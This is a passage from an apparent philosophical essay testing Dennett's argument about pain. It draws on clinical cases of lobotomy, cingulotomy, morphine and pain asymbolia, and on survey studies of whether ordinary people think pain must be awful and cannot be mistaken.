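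The fifth patient had a tumor of the hip bone that kept coming back. One of the doctors had told the patient's wife that her husband might talk about pain but that it wouldn't really bother him. For three weeks he didn't complain of pain, and then he began to talk about it a great deal. At first his wife wrote that it didn't seem to affect him badly, but two weeks later she wrote, "I believe that it does bother him". He could sleep in only one position, and during the day he moved from chair to chair for relief. By January he was drinking a bottle of whiskey a day, which she thought he would give up at once if the pain stopped. That month he told his physician that the pain wasn't at all severe and wasn't the same as before the operation.

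If we had only the physician's letter, this man would look like another patient whom lobotomy had freed from suffering. But his wife, who saw him all day, described a man trying to get away from his pain. She may have misread some of his restlessness, since his leg also twitched. Still, her letters are a reason to be careful with cases where we have only a patient's brief answer to a doctor.

Williams concludes that lobotomy changes how a person reacts to pain but doesn't remove it. He quotes Watts and Freeman, who wrote in 1946 that pain becomes bearable when it is "divorced from its implications", such as the fear of disability and death, and that patients may then accept it "with fortitude". People need fortitude only for unpleasant things, so even lobotomy's leading American advocates apparently didn't think the operation made pain feel neutral.

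### Cingulotomy and what counts as relief

Far more figures are available for cingulotomy, the operation on the anterior cingulate cortex performed on the woman with constant pain after a stroke. *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain*, a review of the research, includes a series of 224 patients, 149 of whom (67 percent) had significant relief after surgery. Among the 156 whom doctors followed for at least three months, 56 percent had significant relief. In a series of 13 people with advanced cancer, about 73 percent said that their pain had fallen by more than half, but in two patients it later returned to its original severity.

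These numbers suggest that the operation often helps, but they don't show what changed. One patient may report relief because her pain is half as strong, and another because he no longer minds a pain that is as strong as ever. Doctors often measure the results on a visual analogue scale, a line on which the patient marks how bad the pain is. We can't distinguish the two patients from a single mark, because "bad" could mean strong or hard to bear.

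Medication use has the same problem as a measure of pain, because people who have stopped minding their pain would also want fewer drugs. The woman with ear cancer stopped asking for sedatives while she still said that she had pain. *Radiofrequency Cingulotomy as a Treatment for Incoercible Pain* reports that both pain scores and the need for medication fell over six months, and treats the fall in medication as a fall in pain. Researchers could avoid some of this confusion by asking each patient to rate the intensity and the unpleasantness of the pain separately. They would also have to make clear that they meant how the pain feels, not how much the patient worries about it.

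### Hypnosis

*The Hypnotic and Hypnotherapeutic Control of Severe Pain* describes a method supposed to be the psychological equivalent of a lobotomy. A doctor tells a hypnotized patient that no stimulus, however intense, can disturb her. She feels the same "pain" as before, but it doesn't disturb, annoy or hurt her. One woman gave birth to her first child this way. The article calls the comparison with lobotomy superficial and limits it to how patients visibly react.

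This seems to be better evidence for Dennett than anything from Cleveland. The shingles patient said only that her pain didn't trouble her, whereas this woman's sensation supposedly didn't hurt at all, and she had taken no drug and had no brain damage. But the doctor had just told her how she would feel. His suggestion may have removed the unpleasantness, or it may only have stopped her from complaining about it. The article also puts "pain" in quotation marks, so it's not entirely clear whether the word still applied.

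Dennett recognizes this difficulty. He says hypnosis might stop a pain from occurring, help someone ignore it, or leave her in pain while making her think and act as if she weren't. Physical measurements may help a little. He notes that when hypnosis makes people say they are in pain, their palms don't show the change in electrical resistance that normally goes with pain. This suggests hypnosis can change what people report without producing everything that usually accompanies the report. We can't infer from this whether the same is true when the suggestion is that nothing will hurt.

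### Immediate unpleasantness and later distress

A pain can be bad for someone in two ways. It can be immediately unpleasant, and it can cause distress about what it means, for example that a cancer has spread or that another attack is coming. The distress usually comes a little later, because it depends on what the person thinks about the pain, and it can continue after the pain has stopped.

For example, Wolff and his colleagues point out that opiates allow women in labor to relax and even sleep between contractions. Between contractions, a woman may feel little or no pain but a lot of dread. A drug that removed only the dread would let her sleep, and the next contraction could still feel as bad as the last.

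The card player may have been in a similar position. He had evidently lost his fear of another attack, but we can't tell from his card game how an attack felt when it came. He could have meant that the attacks were as bad as ever but he no longer spent the rest of the day dreading them.

Aydede, in his review of Grahek's book, describes evidence that many patients still find their pain unpleasant after a lobotomy, a cingulotomy or morphine. When something draws their attention to the pain, they complain bitterly and show the usual bodily signs of aversion. But they are not concerned about the future or about what the pain means for them.

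Patients on morphine may also react normally to new pains. Wolff and his colleagues cite the pharmacologist Arthur Cushny, who observed that morphine can relieve a patient's constant pain and yet leave him feeling a sudden new pain as if he had never had the drug. If morphine had made him unable to find pain unpleasant, he shouldn't have minded the new one either. His reaction is easier to understand if morphine mainly removes distress, because someone with a tumor has months to think about what the pain means, while a sudden jab hurts before anyone can think about it.

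Something similar may happen in mice. *Pain Outcome Determines the Sensitivity to Peripheral Opioid Antagonism of Morphine* (2026) reports that after abdominal surgery, small doses of morphine reduced the animals' heightened sensitivity to pressure and the time they spent licking the wound. In mice that had not had the full operation, a dose large enough to reverse the heightened sensitivity didn't change the normal response to pressure. So a drug can reduce signs of lasting pain without making an animal generally unresponsive. But mice can't report whether they still have a pain that they no longer mind.

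None of this proves that the old pain still felt bad. Morphine might remove the unpleasantness of an established pain but not of a new one. Reactions such as flinching are weak evidence on their own, since anesthetized patients can jerk too. The bitter complaints are better evidence, because they are about the pains that the patients supposedly didn't mind.

The philosopher Adam Shriver lists several things that might have changed when someone says that he has a pain but doesn't mind it. They have different consequences for the awfulness claim:

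- The sensation itself has changed. In that case it may no longer be a pain, and the claim is about pains only.
- The sensation is the same, but he no longer dislikes it. This contradicts the claim, at least if disliking a pain is what makes it awful.
- He still dislikes it but has lost the desire to avoid it. This affects the motivational component, and the pain may be as unpleasant as ever.
- He dislikes it and wants to avoid it as much as before, but thinks about it less often. Whenever he does notice it, it feels bad.

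The awfulness claim doesn't require anyone to be afraid of a pain, so it is also compatible with a loss of distress alone. If the card player's attacks still felt terrible, he is not an exception to the claim, and both of Dennett's premises could be true of him.

Dennett could reply that a pain without any fear or worry would rarely deserve the word "awful". But if the word is that strong, paper cuts are already counterexamples to the claim that all pain is awful, and we don't need cases involving morphine or brain surgery.

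### How far to trust the reports

Drowsiness alone doesn't seem to make people indifferent, which weakens the simplest objection, that the patients were too drugged to know what they were saying. Wolff and his colleagues observed that a barbiturate could make people extremely lethargic and still leave them frightened, with unpleasant thoughts racing through their minds. But sedation may account for some of the effect, since Dennett cites a 1950 paper in which Keats and Beecher reported pain relief from barbiturates at doses that induce sleep. Sedation can't account for the shingles patient's report, because by then she had stopped relying on sedatives.

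Lobotomy could also have left patients too confused to understand the question. Dennett mentions that the philosopher Roger Trigg examined this possibility. Nineteen months after surgery, the shingles patient scored 81 on an IQ test and found it hard to concentrate for long. But she had answered questions accurately within hours of the operation, and nothing in Williams's account suggests that she had forgotten what pain was.

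Apathy is a more serious problem than confusion. The man with the hip tumor sat for hours with his shaving kit in his hand, and someone that apathetic may not bother to complain about a pain that feels bad. The shingles patient spoke only when spoken to for several hours after her operation. Silence from such a patient is poor evidence that she isn't suffering, and a calm "it doesn't trouble me" may not be much better evidence.

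Doctors can also influence what patients say without hypnotizing them. In the online health forum thread *Pain "Relief" by Frontal Cingulumotomy*, Woolie (2021) points out that Foltz and White, who published results of an early form of cingulotomy in 1962, had performed the operations themselves. Their patients had pain that the surgeons considered psychogenic, or physical pain with a strong emotional component. Another forum member suspects that one woman said she was better because she wanted to avoid further surgery. That is a guess, but patients do have reasons to tell a surgeon that the operation worked.

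Dennett can reply that many people give these reports and that they speak the language well. It would be strange if they were all confused or just being polite. The three researchers who took morphine were competent and recognized pain as pain without difficulty. They also noticed that they could be fairly relaxed about severe pain without any morphine, because they were interested in the experiment and knew they could stop it. So there is good reason to believe people who say that they are in pain and don't mind it.

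But competent speakers often say they don't mind something unpleasant, as winter swimmers do about the cold. Dennett himself says we needn't accept everything morphine and lobotomy patients tell us. Even if we accept these reports, they don't give him the exception he needs, because a pain the patients don't mind may still feel bad. Williams doesn't record anyone asking the shingles patient whether the pain felt bad.

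## Do people with pain asymbolia feel pain?

A pinprick is over before anyone can start worrying about what it means, so a lack of anxiety can't explain why someone would feel it as pain but show no sign of disliking it. That explanation remains open for lobotomy patients, who say they no longer mind their chronic pain but still wince at new pains and pull away from them (Bain 2014, *Pains that Don't Hurt*). People with pain asymbolia mostly do neither, which is why Grahek thought theirs was the only clear case of pain that isn't unpleasant at all.

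Dennett needs an example of someone who believes she is in pain but is undergoing nothing awful. A patient with asymbolia seems to be one, but there are few case reports, many are old, and in some the patient said that a pinprick didn't hurt.

### The first patients

In August 1927, Anna H., a 73-year-old saleswoman, entered the psychiatric and neurological clinic of Vienna University after a stroke. Jahn and Steinberg (2020) retell her case in *Die Schmerzasymbolie* from the reports of Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel, who named pain asymbolia in 1928. The stroke had left her with aphasia, a disorder of language, and apraxia, difficulty carrying out intended movements. She also reacted so oddly to painful stimuli that the doctors tested her with every stimulus they could think of. They pricked, hit and pinched her all over, including on the face and tongue. They held a flame to her finger,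 whistled shrilly beside her ear and burned magnesium wire in front of her eyes.

Anna H. noticed the stimuli and took an interest in them. After a strong stimulus her arm or leg might twitch, but she never tried to get away. Sometimes she laughed, or rubbed the spot as if it itched. She lifted her skirt to show the doctors where they had already pricked her thigh, and invited them to go on. When they asked whether she was in pain, she said yes, and she once remarked, "Thank you, that was quite good, that hurt me so much!" She stayed friendly when they threatened her with a knife and a hammer. She also injured herself with a needle and tweezers, apparently out of curiosity.

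Anna H.'s face changed as faces normally do in pain, but the doctors saw no change in her pupils or heart rate. According to Bain, patients whom other doctors described in 1988 did sweat, and their hearts beat faster. So Anna H. may not have had quite the same condition, even though she behaved much as they did.

She died three months after her stroke. The autopsy showed damage to the left parietal lobe, toward the back of the brain, and Schilder thought this had caused the asymbolia. Later researchers have focused more on the insula, a fold of cortex underneath that region. In *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, Klein and Duval (2023) argue that such a large lesion would probably have reached the insula or its connections.

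By 1930 Schilder had collected eleven cases. One 44-year-old woman developed asymbolia after surgeons removed a brain tumor. When a doctor pricked her finger, she complained of pain, smiled and offered him her other fingers. Schilder wondered whether patients like her had mixed feelings about pain or even enjoyed it. In 1937 Stengel and Otto Pötzl described another patient, who came closer to simple indifference and said, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me; that is nothing".

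Other remarks are harder to interpret. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind 2023) quotes a patient from the 1928 report who said, after a prick on the hand, that it hurt but that she didn't know what it really was. She touched her chest and suggested that maybe her heart hurt. In a summary of ten cases from 1931, Schilder and Stengel mention two patients who remembered someone inflicting pain on them but said that they hadn't felt it. The two doctors concluded that the brain damage made it impossible "to build up a full perception of pain". In his later book *The Image and Appearance of the Human Body*, however, Schilder described the asymbolic patient as disregarding "the pain he actually feels".

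### The cases from 1948 and 1988

Jack Rubins and Emanuel Friedman described several more patients in 1948. They tested reactions to painful stimuli by pricking patients with pins, applying heat and cold, injecting histamine, and cutting off the blood supply to a muscle. One patient held a lighted match until it had almost burned her fingers. Another sometimes gave a feeble "ouch" but never pulled away. Two said repeatedly that the pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. A doctor warned one woman that he was going to hurt her, then pricked her. She answered, "didn't hurt me". She could tell sharp from dull, and her sense of touch seemed otherwise normal.

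The patients who denied that it hurt can't help Dennett, because as far as we can tell they believed that they weren't in pain.

The most careful study is Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda's *Asymbolia for pain* (1988). They counted people as asymbolic only if they were alert, cooperative, free of dementia and confusion, and perceived pain normally. Six patients qualified. Five had had strokes, and one had a hematoma (a collection of blood) after an injury. All six had damage on one side of the brain that included the insula.

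The researchers applied heat and heavy pressure, bent joints too far, squeezed the Achilles tendon, and pricked and pinched the skin. None of the patients withdrew, grimaced or got angry with the researchers, and some laughed. Five of the six also ignored spoken threats. The patients seemed unable to learn to protect themselves, and according to Bain, this occasionally led to serious injuries outside the laboratory.

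Three of the patients were also given an electric shock of increasing strength and said when it first became painful and when it became intolerable. On average, they first called it painful at 5.1 milliamperes, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. Berthier and his colleagues did not consider this difference significant, though they were unlikely to detect a 30 percent difference with only three patients. The groups differed far more in endurance, the gap between the first painful level and the intolerable one, which Griffith and Kind calculate was more than 600 percent greater in the patients.

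This is probably the best evidence that people with asymbolia recognize pain, but it doesn't prove that they feel it. The patients had felt ordinary pain for decades, and they may have been reporting the level at which a shock normally hurts. Similarly, someone who used to hate loud music might still be able to say when it reaches the volume that used to bother her.

The other half of the test suggests that the patients may have felt some unpleasantness. If they eventually called a shock intolerable, perhaps they disliked it. The philosopher Richard Gray suggests instead that the shock was too intense, whether or not it was painful. Thomas Park, another philosopher, thinks pain in asymbolia is still unpleasant, but drastically less so than normal. If Park is right, these patients are exceptions to the claim that pain is always awful, but only if "awful" means more than slightly unpleasant.

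The brain damage doesn't settle this either. In 1965 the neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that a lesion of the insula could cut the connection between areas that analyze bodily sensations and the limbic system, which produces the emotional response. The patient would then perceive the pain without being upset by it. However, *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who still responded emotionally to pain despite extensive damage to the insula on both sides, as well as to the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala (part of the limbic system). It also notes that Berthier's group tested their patients soon after their strokes, that the damage often extended beyond the insula, and that nobody had since replicated the finding. Damage to the insula is therefore not enough to cause asymbolia, and a scan can't confirm what a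 patient says about her pain.

### People who have never felt pain

In 1955 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* wrote about an eight-year-old boy who showed his father a bleeding hand and asked, "Daddy, does that hurt?" The magazine called his condition pain asymbolia. Jahn and Steinberg think this was probably a mistake, since all of Schilder's asymbolia patients were adults with acquired brain damage. The boy had never felt pain, so he probably had congenital insensitivity to pain.

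People with this condition usually notice a cut or a blow, but they have to learn which sensations mean danger. Many are seriously injured early in life, and Aydede writes that most do not live past their twenties. They are no more likely than an asymbolic patient to pull a hand away from a pin, so an observer could easily confuse the two conditions. But they don't claim to be in pain, so they aren't the kind of exception Dennett needs.

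Bain gives several reasons to think that asymbolia is different from congenital insensitivity to pain. People with asymbolia felt pain normally for most of their lives, they seem to understand the concept of pain, and they say that they still feel it. They also seem worse at learning what to avoid than people born unable to feel pain. Someone who has never felt pain may still take care not to get burned, because she doesn't want a damaged hand.

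*Congenital insensitivity to noxious stimuli* (1975) describes a 25-year-old man who felt nothing when researchers stimulated the pulp of a tooth, which reliably hurts other people. Normally painful shocks to his face did produce a sensation, but not a disagreeable one. He could not say whether this was pain without its unpleasantness, because he had no ordinary pain to compare it with. An asymbolic patient can compare what she feels now with the pains she remembers, so it matters a great deal what she says and whether she understands the question.

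### Unpleasantness without pain

Grahek also looked for the opposite case, in which someone has the unpleasantness of pain without the sensation, and he relied on a single patient for it. If the sensation and the unpleasantness can each occur without the other, they show a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists take as evidence that two processes are at least partly separate.

In *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (1999), Ploner and colleagues describe a 57-year-old man who had had a stroke in the part of the right hemisphere that receives sensations from the body. They stimulated his left hand with a laser that normally causes a sharp, precisely located heat pain. At higher intensities he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling "somewhere between fingertips and shoulder", and he wanted to avoid it. He was cooperative and articulate, but he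 couldn't describe the feeling further, and he rejected every word on a list the researchers offered him, which included "hot", "burning", "slight pain" and "intense pain".

Aydede considers this a striking and uncontroversial case of unpleasantness without the sensation of pain. But many readers think the man simply had a pain he couldn't locate. He had some idea of where it was, after all, and it got worse as the laser got stronger. People with a stomach ache may not be able to say much more than that, though they would usually accept the word "pain".

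Even if we accept the case, Grahek draws too much from it. He concludes that the sensation and the unpleasantness are both necessary for pain and that neither is sufficient. Aydede objects that the case could show only that unpleasantness isn't sufficient. The case gives no reason to think that every pain must be unpleasant, and asymbolia seems to suggest that some pains need not be.

The case also has little bearing on Dennett's contradiction. The awfulness claim doesn't imply that everything awful is a pain, and incorrigibility doesn't apply to this man because he didn't believe he was in pain. If he was in pain without knowing it, that counts only against self-intimation.

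### Are the reports good enough?

Griffith and Kind argue that philosophers should stop using asymbolia as evidence about pain. They object that the cases are too rare, that most of the patients had trouble with language, and that the patients contradict one another. They also make a separate argument about whether a part of pain can itself be a pain.

The trouble with language is the most worrying of these. In 1940 R. E. Hemphill and Stengel described a man with word deafness, who could hear speech but not understand it. A truck almost ran him over because he didn't move, even though he recognized its horn. Hemphill and Stengel noted that most people with asymbolia have some form of word deafness. If a patient can't reliably understand the word "hurt", we can't learn much from her saying that something hurts, especially if the doctor has just asked, "Did that hurt?" Five of the ten patients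 in the 1931 summary recovered from their asymbolia as their aphasia improved, but Jahn and Steinberg report that in some of Schilder's cases the two conditions changed independently.

Griffith and Kind think the evidence clearly shows only that the patients can tell one harmful stimulus from another, know roughly when a stimulus would hurt a healthy person, and don't try to avoid harmful stimuli. They compare asymbolia to muteness. One person may be unable to speak because surgeons have removed her larynx, and another because brain damage prevents her from forming sentences. Similarly, asymbolia might be a symptom of several disorders, with a different experience in each.

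Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, agree that the condition is rare and the reports ambiguous, but they don't think this is a reason to dismiss it. On a strict view of neuropsychological method, one rigorously documented patient is enough to establish a dissociation. Patients with asymbolia often have other problems too, but this matters less, because a stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied and can easily affect both language and the response to pain even if the two are unrelated.

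They are right that cases are rare, and the point applies to Dennett too, since he needs only one genuine exception. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30, which would be enough if one of them were convincing.

It is hard to find a clear case of a patient who had no language problems and reported feeling pain. Duval and Klein say that some patients had no aphasia and described what they felt as pain. But when Griffith and Kind look for patients with little or no aphasia, their example is the group from 1948, in which two people denied that the pinprick hurt. The patient who said "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me" had conduction aphasia. This mainly makes it hard to repeat words and usually leaves comprehension fairly intact, so the patient's report is still evidence, though not ideal. The six patients from 1988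 are probably the best candidates. Griffith and Kind suspect that they had language problems too, although the 1988 researchers had excluded anyone who was confused.

Duval and Klein have two explanations for the patients who said that nothing hurt. Some may have been unsure what to call an experience that was only partly like their old pains. Those who never called anything pain may have been insensitive to pain and misdiagnosed with asymbolia. This is reasonable, and Bain also counts people as asymbolic only if they say they feel pain. But if we define the condition this way, the fact that all asymbolic patients report pain isn't evidence that they feel it. We have to judge each report on its merits, and there will be fewer than 30 reports.

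Duval and Klein think the underlying disagreement is about how to classify the condition. In their historical article, they trace two approaches back to the nineteenth century. German neurologists used "asymbolia" for a specific failure to connect a sign or a sensation with its meaning, and Schilder and Stengel extended the term to pain. French psychiatrists treated indifference to pain as one symptom among many in people who felt detached from their bodies or emotions. In 1907, Paul Sollier described a woman who said that a pinprick felt as if someone were doing it to another person. In 1928, one of Pierre Janet's patients spoke of "a pain that did not reach the soul".

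If asymbolia is a specific deficit, we should expect it to be rare and to occur alongside other effects of brain damage. If it is an extreme form of detachment, the evidence doesn't depend on a few stroke patients, because milder detachment is common. By some estimates, up to 70 percent of people experience depersonalization, a feeling of being estranged from oneself, at least once. But these milder cases are less useful to Dennett. Janet's patient seems to have still found the pain at least a little unpleasant, since the patient said that the pinch, or whatever it was, was painful and that the arm "felt like withdrawing".

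A new case could help answer this question more than rereading the old reports. The program for the Australasian Association of Philosophy's July conference, AAP (2026), lists a talk on a recent case in which doctors used a full range of modern techniques. The speakers argue that none of the main theories is adequate, whether it treats asymbolia as a disconnection in the brain, as depersonalization or as something other than real pain.

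### What the patients may have lost

Grahek argues that the patients' pain has lost its unpleasantness because the lesion prevents the emotional signal from joining the sensory one. The patient recognizes the sensation as pain but doesn't find it bad. If he is right, Dennett's exception is real and the awfulness claim is false. Incorrigibility survives, because a patient who believes she is in pain is right.

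Colin Klein thinks that asymbolia changes the patient rather than the pain. Grahek's account doesn't explain why someone would ignore a threat that hasn't hurt him yet, such as a knife or an approaching truck. Klein suggests that these patients "no longer care about the physical integrity of their bodies". He compares asymbolia with depersonalization, in which people feel sensations that don't seem to be their own, and *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* supports the comparison. The implications for Dennett depend on whether the pain still feels bad. Bain takes Klein to say that it does, but that it no longer moves the patient to act. On that reading, the patient is no exception to the awfulness claim, and both of Dennett's premises can stand. But as Griffith and Kind describe Klein's later view, pain is a command from the body to protect some part of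 it, and suffering is a separate reaction to the command. A patient could then have the pain without the suffering, which would make the awfulness claim false.

Bain combines the two explanations. He agrees with Klein that the patients don't care about their bodies, but he doesn't think their pain feels as bad as other people's. If it did, it would be hard to explain why they don't grimace or report anything unpleasant. He proposes that a pain is unpleasant because it presents damage to one's body as bad, and that it can do this only for someone who cares about her body. Bain offers this tentatively, since he isn't sure that the condition exists in the pure form philosophers describe. If he is right, the exception is real, and one of Dennett's premises is false. Bain prefers to believe the patients when they say they feel pain, which means giving up the awfulness claim. But he would also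 accept a version on which only an unpleasant experience counts as pain. In that case, the patients would be wrong to think they are in pain, and incorrigibility would be false instead.

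## Do people ordinarily believe that pain must be awful and that they cannot be wrong about it?

If ordinary speakers never thought that every pain must be awful, little is lost by giving up the awfulness claim, as Bain prefers to do. Dennett's argument would also fail, because it works only if the ordinary concept requires both awfulness and incorrigibility. His first critics answered him with their own intuitions. More recently, researchers have put similar questions to people with little or no training in philosophy.

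### The critics' denial

Conee (1984), in *A defense of pain*, denied that the ordinary concept of pain includes the requirements Dennett attributes to it. Kaufman (1985) and Guirguis (1998) also denied this, and Kaufman added that we could repair the concept if it turned out to be faulty.

In *Pain Is Not a Natural Kind*, the philosopher Jennifer Corns (2012) argues that people ordinarily think of pain as a complex experience that typically includes sensation, perception, emotion, thought and behavior. None of these is necessary for pain, or enough on its own. On this view, pain is typically awful, but a pain that isn't awful is just unusual. Corns thinks philosophers go wrong when they try to tighten this loose concept into a definition.

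Her main evidence comes from Dennett's own cases. When patients on morphine or after a lobotomy say they have a pain they don't mind, other people accept this. If listeners thought every pain must be awful, they would have to tell the patient he was wrong, either about having a pain or about not minding it.

This argument has some force, but people might accept the report for other reasons. They could take the patient to mean only that he has stopped worrying about a pain that still feels bad. Or they might be polite, since few people argue with a patient about what he feels. Corns has no survey of how people respond to such patients.

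Dennett could reply that Corns makes his position stricter than it is. He lists incorrigibility among "our stock of pre-theoretical intuitions", and an intuition can be strong and widespread without being part of a word's definition. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn't Painful* says that it can seem obvious from the armchair that every pain must hurt, but that clinical cases have since shaken philosophers' confidence in this. Corns could take their change of mind as a sign that the concept never required pain to hurt, while Dennett could say that they had relied on that requirement until they met cases that conflicted with it.

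But this reply makes his conclusion harder to support. If people drop a claim as soon as they encounter an exception, they weren't treating it as a condition that every pain has to meet.

### Pains that nobody feels

Most of the surveys are about unfelt pain. In *Unfelt pain*, Reuter and Sytsma (2018) report 17 studies of more than 1,600 native English speakers. They based several of the studies on examples that philosophers had used to show that unfelt pain is absurd.

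One was Aydede's example of a man with a damaged thigh who takes a perfectly effective painkiller and, intuitively, isn't in pain. In the survey version, Sally burns her hand and takes a pill. When a doctor presses on the hand ten minutes later, she says it doesn't hurt, but it hurts the next morning, after the drug has worn off. About two-thirds of participants said there was a pain in her hand at the first examination, even though she didn't feel it.

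The philosopher Christopher Hill imagined a wounded soldier who has a severe pain but, because of a fault in his brain, is not conscious of it. Hill reported that everyone he asked was inclined to dismiss this as absurd. But Reuter and Sytsma used George Orwell's account of being shot by a sniper in the Spanish Civil War, in which his broken arm began to hurt only some time later, and most participants thought the pain had been there all along.

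| What participants considered | Number of people | Share who accepted an unfelt pain |
|---|---|---|
| An injured patient absorbed in a conversation, film or book | 31 | 90.3% |
| Sally's burned hand, in three wordings | 67, 88 and 156 | 67.2%, 62.5% and 70.5% |
| Orwell's arm before it began to hurt | 47 | 83.0% |
| Soldiers who feel their wounds only after the battle | 57 | 70.2% |
| Greg, a soldier who dies without ever feeling his wound | 97 | 67.0% |
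| "Is it possible to have a pain that is not felt?" | 64 | 60.9% |

These figures come from questions with only two possible answers, which may have made people look more certain than they were. When 42 other people judged Orwell's case on a seven-point scale with "not sure" in the middle, only 59.5 percent leaned toward an unfelt pain. Answers to general questions also varied with the wording. Of 204 people, 46.1 percent said that all pains are felt, the most common answer, but only 8.5 percent of another 106 said that when you have a pain, you feel it all of the time. Perhaps many people think that a pain can go unnoticed for a while but that someone has to feel it eventually. Greg's case counts against that, since he never felt his pain.

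These results are evidence against self-intimation, but Dennett doesn't use that claim to derive his contradiction. One can believe both that soldiers overlook pains and that nobody ever falsely thinks he is in pain.

Even the evidence against self-intimation is weaker than the percentages suggest. Participants judged whether there was a pain in Sally's hand, and some of them might have hesitated to say that Sally was in pain. *Is the folk concept of pain polyeidic?* (Borg, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot study in which participants were asked about the person instead. Maya, an ice skater, falls and injures her wrist. It swells and bruises, but she says both at the time and later that it didn't hurt. Participants rated the statement that Maya had pain from the injury on a scale from 1 (clearly agree) to 7 (clearly disagree). The average rating was 5.79, so they tended to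 disagree.

Greg and Maya both have an obvious injury that never hurts. Most people said that Greg had a pain, but people tended to say that Maya didn't. Differences between the stories may explain this. Greg's story begins with soldiers who feel severe pain once the battle is over, which suggests that he would have felt it too if he had lived. Maya survives and still never feels pain.

Borg and colleagues also question the samples in the earlier surveys. Some were small, and some came from a website that offers a free personality test. Every case involved acute pain, usually with an obvious injury. People with chronic pain that moves around the body might be less inclined to think of pain as something in a damaged hand. Reuter and Sytsma agree that patients in pain clinics would be worth surveying.

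### Being wrong about one's own pain

Kevin Reuter, Dustin Phillips and Justin Sytsma tested something closer to incorrigibility in 2014. In one of their stories, Jenny is trying a new antidepressant that may have strange side effects. As she walks down the street, it suddenly feels as if there is a pain in her ankle. When asked, "Is it possible that Jenny merely hallucinated the pain?", 64.5 percent of participants said yes.

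If Jenny believes that she is in pain but is only hallucinating it, her belief is false, and incorrigibility fails. So does Kripke's claim that whatever feels like pain is pain. But participants may not have understood "hallucinated" as a philosopher would. When people say that a pain is all in someone's head, they often mean that the person hurts although nothing is wrong with their body. Some participants may therefore have thought that the drug had given Jenny a real pain in a healthy ankle. More than a third did not accept that she could have hallucinated the pain.

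Reuter and Sytsma write that in related experiments, more than 80 percent of participants agreed that people can be under an illusion about how intense a pain is, and more than 70 percent agreed that people can be under an illusion about where it is. Someone who makes either mistake is still right that she is in pain, so neither result counts against incorrigibility as Dennett uses the term. But the results cast doubt on Aydede's version of the argument, in which the patient must also be infallible about whether her pain is painful. If people can misjudge how strong a pain is, they can presumably misjudge how unpleasant it is.

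In *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power*, Borg, Fisher and colleagues (2021) asked 69 people to rate 60 statements about pain from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). On average, participants agreed slightly that it is possible to hallucinate pain (4.70). They were almost neutral on whether someone who feels as if she is in pain can be wrong (4.16), but agreed somewhat more when the statement gave an example, such as mistaking heat or cold for pain (4.61). They also agreed slightly that "a person cannot be wrong about whether or not they have pain" (4.36). If people were as firmly committed to incorrigibility as Dennett thinks, we would expect much stronger agreement with that last statement.

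Participants had a clearer opinion about Bob, who says that his lower back hurts although his doctor has run every possible test and found nothing. They tended to disagree that Bob was probably mistaken about having pain (3.13). *An Experimental-Linguistic Study of the Folk Concept of Pain* (Coninx, Willemsen and Reuter, 2022) describes a similar result from Tim Salomons and his colleagues. Most of the participants in that study said that a person was in pain if she reported feeling it while someone stimulated her brain directly, even though nothing had changed in the rest of her body.

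So people seem to give sufferers a lot of authority about their own pain without thinking they can never be wrong. They believe Bob even when the tests find nothing, but they can doubt Jenny because they know a specific reason her experience might mislead her. The card player is more like Jenny, since a surgeon had just cut connections in his brain. Someone who ordinarily trusts people about their pain could still wonder whether the card player was right about his own.

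Reuter had earlier looked for evidence outside surveys. In 2011 he searched corpora, large collections of ordinary text, for English expressions about pain. People tended to say they "have" a pain when it was strong and "feel" one when it was mild. He compared this with the way people report how things look, sound or smell, and concluded that they distinguish the appearance of pain from its reality. But "feel" may simply suit faint sensations. Someone who says she feels a slight breeze doesn't usually doubt that there is one.

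### Pains that aren't unpleasant

Anyone who accepts unfelt pains must accept an exception to the awfulness claim, because a pain that nobody feels isn't awful to anyone. But a defender of the claim can easily restrict it to pains that people feel. The card player is a problem even for the restricted claim, since he apparently felt his pains. We can't tell from the surveys about unfelt or hallucinated pain what people would say about him.

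Reuter and Sytsma came a little closer to asking whether pain must be awful when they repeated some of their questions with "hurt" in place of "felt". Of 264 people, 41.3 percent said that all pains hurt, 18.9 percent that most do and 38.6 percent that some do. When they asked another 155 people how much of the time a pain hurts while you have it, only 12.9 percent said all of the time. In a group of 51, 90.2 percent thought that a person could have a pain that doesn't hurt for a while, and 86.3 percent said that they had had one themselves.

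That result may not show that people widely reject the awfulness claim, because they were probably thinking of something like a headache that they forget about during a film. Almost the same share of the 51 respondents, 92.2 percent, said that a person could have a pain that she doesn't feel for a while. A pain that doesn't hurt only because the person isn't feeling it doesn't help us understand a man who feels his pain and doesn't mind it.

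The ratings Borg and colleagues collected fit this reading. Their participants agreed that "all pains hurt" (5.32) and that a person can have a pain that doesn't hurt for a time (4.96). Both can be true if every pain hurts at some point. Someone who thinks so could accept a headache that comes and goes but still deny that a patient could feel a pain all day without it ever hurting.

Coninx and colleagues tested whether people infer unpleasantness from reports of pain. In their first experiment, 262 people read a single sentence spoken by a man named Tom and rated what they could infer from it, from 1 (cannot be inferred) to 9 (can be inferred with certainty). Those who read "I have a pain in my arm" were very confident that Tom felt something unpleasant (8.19) and less confident that something was physically wrong with his arm (6.22). When Tom said that he didn't have a pain in his arm, the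 rating for unpleasantness fell to 3.12. People's confidence that he felt something unpleasant therefore depended on whether he said he had a pain, whereas they inferred from both sentences that he had an arm.

The second experiment tested whether Tom could say he had a pain and then deny that it felt unpleasant without contradicting himself. Each of 408 people read one of seven short conversations, four of them about pain. In one, Tom says that he has a pain in his arm, and Sally asks whether he means that he is feeling something unpleasant there. Tom says no, his arm feels perfectly fine. Participants rated whether he had contradicted himself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes), and the average was 7.27. The average was 5.95 when he denied that anything was physically wrong with the arm, and 1.22 in a conversation about whether he needed help.

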